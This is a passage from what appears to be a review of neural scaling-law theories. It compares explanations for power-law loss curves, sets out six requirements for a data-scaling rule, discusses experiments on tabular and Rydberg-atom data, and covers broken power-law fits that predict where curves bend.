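Another theorem in the paper assumes less. Suppose all patterns follow the same curve g, stretched according to their frequency, so that q_k = g(c·t·p_k^z) for some constant c. The excess loss then falls with exponent s/((1+s)·z). The shape of g changes only the coefficient, so the loss on each pattern does not have to drop suddenly. For example, when s = 1 and z = 1, the exponent is 1/2 whether the loss on each pattern falls as e^−u or as 1/(1 + u), where u = c·t·p_k. The total is 1.77 times as large in the second case.

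The loss on each pattern must fall faster than the total loss. If it falls only as u^(−1/3), while the frequencies alone would give an exponent of 1/2, the integral that determines the coefficient is infinite and the theorem fails. The slower decline then sets the exponent, as Kühn and colleagues found for the softmax.

Zou and colleagues tested their laws on a two-layer network that learned to reproduce each of 1,000 tokens, so the patterns were independent by construction. For five tails, the data exponents came within 0.03 of the predictions. The values of z ranged from 1.65 to 2.49, although the paper treats a value of about 2 as a fundamental property of training. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiments, the corresponding value was 0.81.

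Zou and colleagues also claim to reconcile two conflicting recommendations for spending extra computation. Kaplan and colleagues favoured much larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues favoured increasing model size and data equally. Zou and colleagues say that Kaplan's recommendation is best when training steps are the bottleneck and Hoffmann's is best when data are. But their formulas imply that model size should grow faster when data are the bottleneck. With s = 0.5, z = 2 and k* proportional to N, the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.25 when steps are the bottleneck, and to the power 0.40 when data are. The order is the same for any z above 1.

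### Six requirements

The derivation for training steps contains a rule about single samples. A sample of pattern k multiplies q_k by a factor below 1 and leaves every other pattern unchanged. Goyal and colleagues were looking for this kind of rule, but it is incomplete. The factor depends on how common the pattern is in the training pool, so the same sample would have a different effect in a different pool. The rule also does not cover pools that change during training.

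A complete axiom would have to specify at least six things:

1. The state that a sample acts on. This could be a sample count, the current loss, or a list with an entry for each skill or direction.
2. What makes one sample more useful than another in that state.
3. The effect of repetition, including harm. Novikov proved that in a model of mastery without forgetting, the error never rises, however the chance of mastery varies. The rising losses measured under heavy repetition therefore call for forgetting, interference between samples or some other mechanism outside that model.
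4. The floor, for each kind of test item.
5. The role of model size and of the training schedule.
6. How to obtain the rule for a mixture from the rules for its pools.

The table compares the main candidates on these points.

| Candidate | State | What makes samples differ | Repeats | Floor | Model size and schedule | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling utility | Sample count and excess loss | Exponent of the pool | Exponent shrinks each epoch | Added separately | Neither | Exponents average |
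| Effective data | Effective sample count | Weight or discount of the pool | Count for less | Added separately | Size in some versions | Counts add if exponents are equal |
| Rule without a clock | Excess loss | Exponent and coefficient of the pool | Not covered | Added separately | Neither | Steeper pool takes over |
| Items and skills | A count for each skill | Skill that the sample needs | Help only with unlearned skills | Noise, and skills that do not fit | Size limits the number of skills | Frequencies average |
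| Smooth surface | Positions of all samples | Distance from other samples | Exact repeats add nothing | Noise | Size limits the resolution | Densities average |
| Spectrum | Error in each direction | Strength in each direction | Reduce the remaining training error | Noise, and directions left out | Both | Information adds up by direction |
| Usable context | Estimated correlations | Not specified | Only distinct text counts | Entropy with unlimited context | Assumes enough of both | Not worked out |
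| Softmax | Confidence of the model | Closeness of the top options | Assumes fresh samples | Entropy of the target | Both | Exponent unchanged |

The spectral theory comes closest to meeting all six requirements, but only for fixed features.

Mixtures are difficult mainly for rules whose state is a single number. In a model of separate items, a mixture of two pools is another pool with averaged frequencies, so the rule keeps its form even if the exponent changes. Such a rule can also determine the best mixture. Novikov solved this problem for a learner that masters a situation the first time it sees it. Suppose four situations will make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the learner's later work. The best training shares are 43%, 35%, 22% and 0% with five samples, and 29%, 27%, 24% and 20% with 20 samples. Matching the training shares to the later frequencies is better than using equal shares with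 five samples, but worse with 20. Nobody has the list of items or skills needed to do this calculation for real text.

### One shape, several causes

We cannot choose between the explanations in the table from a learning curve alone, because several mechanisms produce the same shape. The formula β = s/(1+s) also appeared independently in research on debugging, assembly and repair work. Novikov concludes that inferring a learner's internal structure from the shape of its curve is methodologically incorrect. This is convincing for a single curve, but experiments that change only the data or only the learner can still distinguish the explanations.

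A leading hypothesis, according to Lavie and colleagues in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, is that scaling laws reflect the structure of the data and not only the learning algorithm. On this view, a good architecture and training method only remove obstacles, and the loss curve then depends on the supply of ever rarer regularities in the data. The objective must also reward learning these regularities. Predicting the next token rewards learning almost any regularity in a text, whereas labelling parts of speech rewards learning only a few.

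The hypothesis requires a heavy tail of regularities that improve prediction, and heavy-tailed frequencies in the data do not guarantee one. For example, tosses of a thousand coins, with chances of heads ranging from one in two to one in a million, produce outcomes of widely varying frequency, but a model has nothing more to learn once it has estimated one number per coin. A heavy tail of useful regularities is also much harder to measure than a heavy tail of word frequencies.

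Liu and Gore instead attribute the exponents to the softmax and to sharply peaked target distributions, and expect neither to change.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, tested learners that differ much more than two transformers do. They trained nine methods, including decision trees and neural networks, on eight prediction tasks such as flight delays, weather and bank fraud, using training sets of 10,000 to about ten million rows. They then fitted 71 learning curves with a power law plus a floor, first with a separate exponent for each curve and then with one exponent per dataset.

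Sharing the exponent reduced the share of variation explained by less than one percentage point on seven of the eight datasets, and by about three points on the eighth. The shared exponents ranged from 0.0055 for delivery times to 0.34 for financial market data. Decision trees have no layers or attention, so if the exponent comes from the mathematics of neural networks, it is hard to explain why trees should share it.

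The fits are less decisive than they look. Each curve has its own coefficient and floor, which can hide a difference in exponent when there are at most eleven training sizes. The curve for delivery times has an exponent of 0.0055, so a thousandfold increase in data removes only 4% of the excess error, and the curve is nearly logarithmic. Most test rows came from later periods than the training rows, so the exponents partly reflect changes over time.

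Rubachev and colleagues also tested tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that read the training rows as context. The models' learning curves differed considerably on the same data, sometimes between versions of one model. A dataset may therefore determine the exponent for one broad class of learners but not for all.

In *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?*, Berman, Kao and colleagues (2026) instead kept the learner fixed and changed the data. They trained a transformer on simulated measurements of a 6 × 6 array of Rydberg atoms, which are excited so strongly that they influence one another at a distance. Each measurement is a sequence of 36 zeros and ones. Correlations between the atoms extend over many distances at once when a laser setting is near its critical value of about 1.1, but fade quickly with distance when it is far from that value.

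At settings of 1.05 and 1.17, a power law with a floor explained 98% to 99% of the variation in validation loss, with data exponents of 0.66 and 0.79. At −0.36 and 2.94, the fits were worse and the constants varied more between random seeds. Berman and colleagues also measured how much one atom's state reveals about another's at each distance. Near the critical value, this information fell steeply with distance at first and then more slowly. The information shared between characters in news articles and online answers followed the same pattern.

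These results fit the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which correlations at longer distances become detectable with more data. Correlations also faded more slowly at the setting with the larger exponent, as the theory predicts if the entropy exponent γ stayed the same. But the amount of data varied only tenfold, and no two atoms were more than about seven spacings apart. A poor fit can also mean that the loss hardly changed and random variation dominated. Berman and colleagues did not compare the power law with another curve. Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws with random walks whose correlations fell exponentially, so long-range correlations cannot be necessary in general. Berman and colleagues conclude that scaling is a property of the model and the data together.

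### When the curve should bend

The candidates differ more in what they predict beyond the measured range than in how well they fit within it.

- Under falling utility, fresh data from one pool never produce a bend in the excess loss. If training switches to another pool, the slope changes at once to that of the new pool.
- Under the rule without a clock, such a switch can make the loss fall much faster or slower at first.
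- Under effective data, the curve flattens above the floor if a pool keeps repeating.
- If a list of items is finite, the curve steepens when the rare ones run out.
- On a smooth surface, the exponent stays the same until the model is too small to use finer detail.
- A finite spectrum also makes the curve steepen if there is no noise. With noise, a change in the learning rate or batch size can bend the curve.
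- If usable context sets the pace, the curve bends when the context reaches a distance at which the correlations start to fade at a different rate. It levels off when the context window is full.
- Under the softmax theory, the exponent approaches 1/3 once predictions become sharply peaked, and the law ends when the model is about as confident as the target distribution.

A sum of power laws can only become shallower on logarithmic axes, because the slowest one eventually dominates. A floor has the same effect. A curve that becomes steeper must therefore have another cause, such as a list that is running out, a skill that depends on earlier ones or a change in training.

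Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, fit curves that can bend in either direction. With one input and one bend towards a steeper slope, the core of their formula is

L = E + b·n^(−c_0)·[1 + (n^(c_1)/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

The exponent changes from c_0 to c_0 + c_1 around the point where n^(c_1) = d, and a smaller f makes the change sharper. With c_0 = 0.1 and c_1 = 0.25, for example, it rises from 0.1 to 0.35. The full formula takes several inputs, such as model size, training steps and learning rate. It also has a term for overfitting, so the loss can rise again.

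Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and several others to smaller runs and used them to predict larger ones. Their formula was the most accurate on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the Chinchilla runs, its typical error in the loss was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the standard formula. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs with repeated text, it was 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the effective-data formula.

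Flexibility alone does not explain the full version's accuracy, because three simplified versions can also approximate any smooth curve with enough bends, yet they predicted less accurately on most tasks. The full version includes further assumptions, such as how the limits from different resources combine. It does not explain why a bend occurs, and researchers have to choose the number of bends by testing on held-out runs.

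It also cannot predict a bend from far away. Caballero and colleagues studied a network learning the parity of four bits among 40, a task on which the loss does not visibly fall for the first few hundred steps. Their formula predicted the later fall accurately from runs close enough to it. Even in a noiseless simulation, predicting beyond a bend required some of the fitted points to lie near it. A theory could predict the bend earlier if researchers could measure its cause separately, for example by finding the distance at which correlations in a text change their rate of decline.
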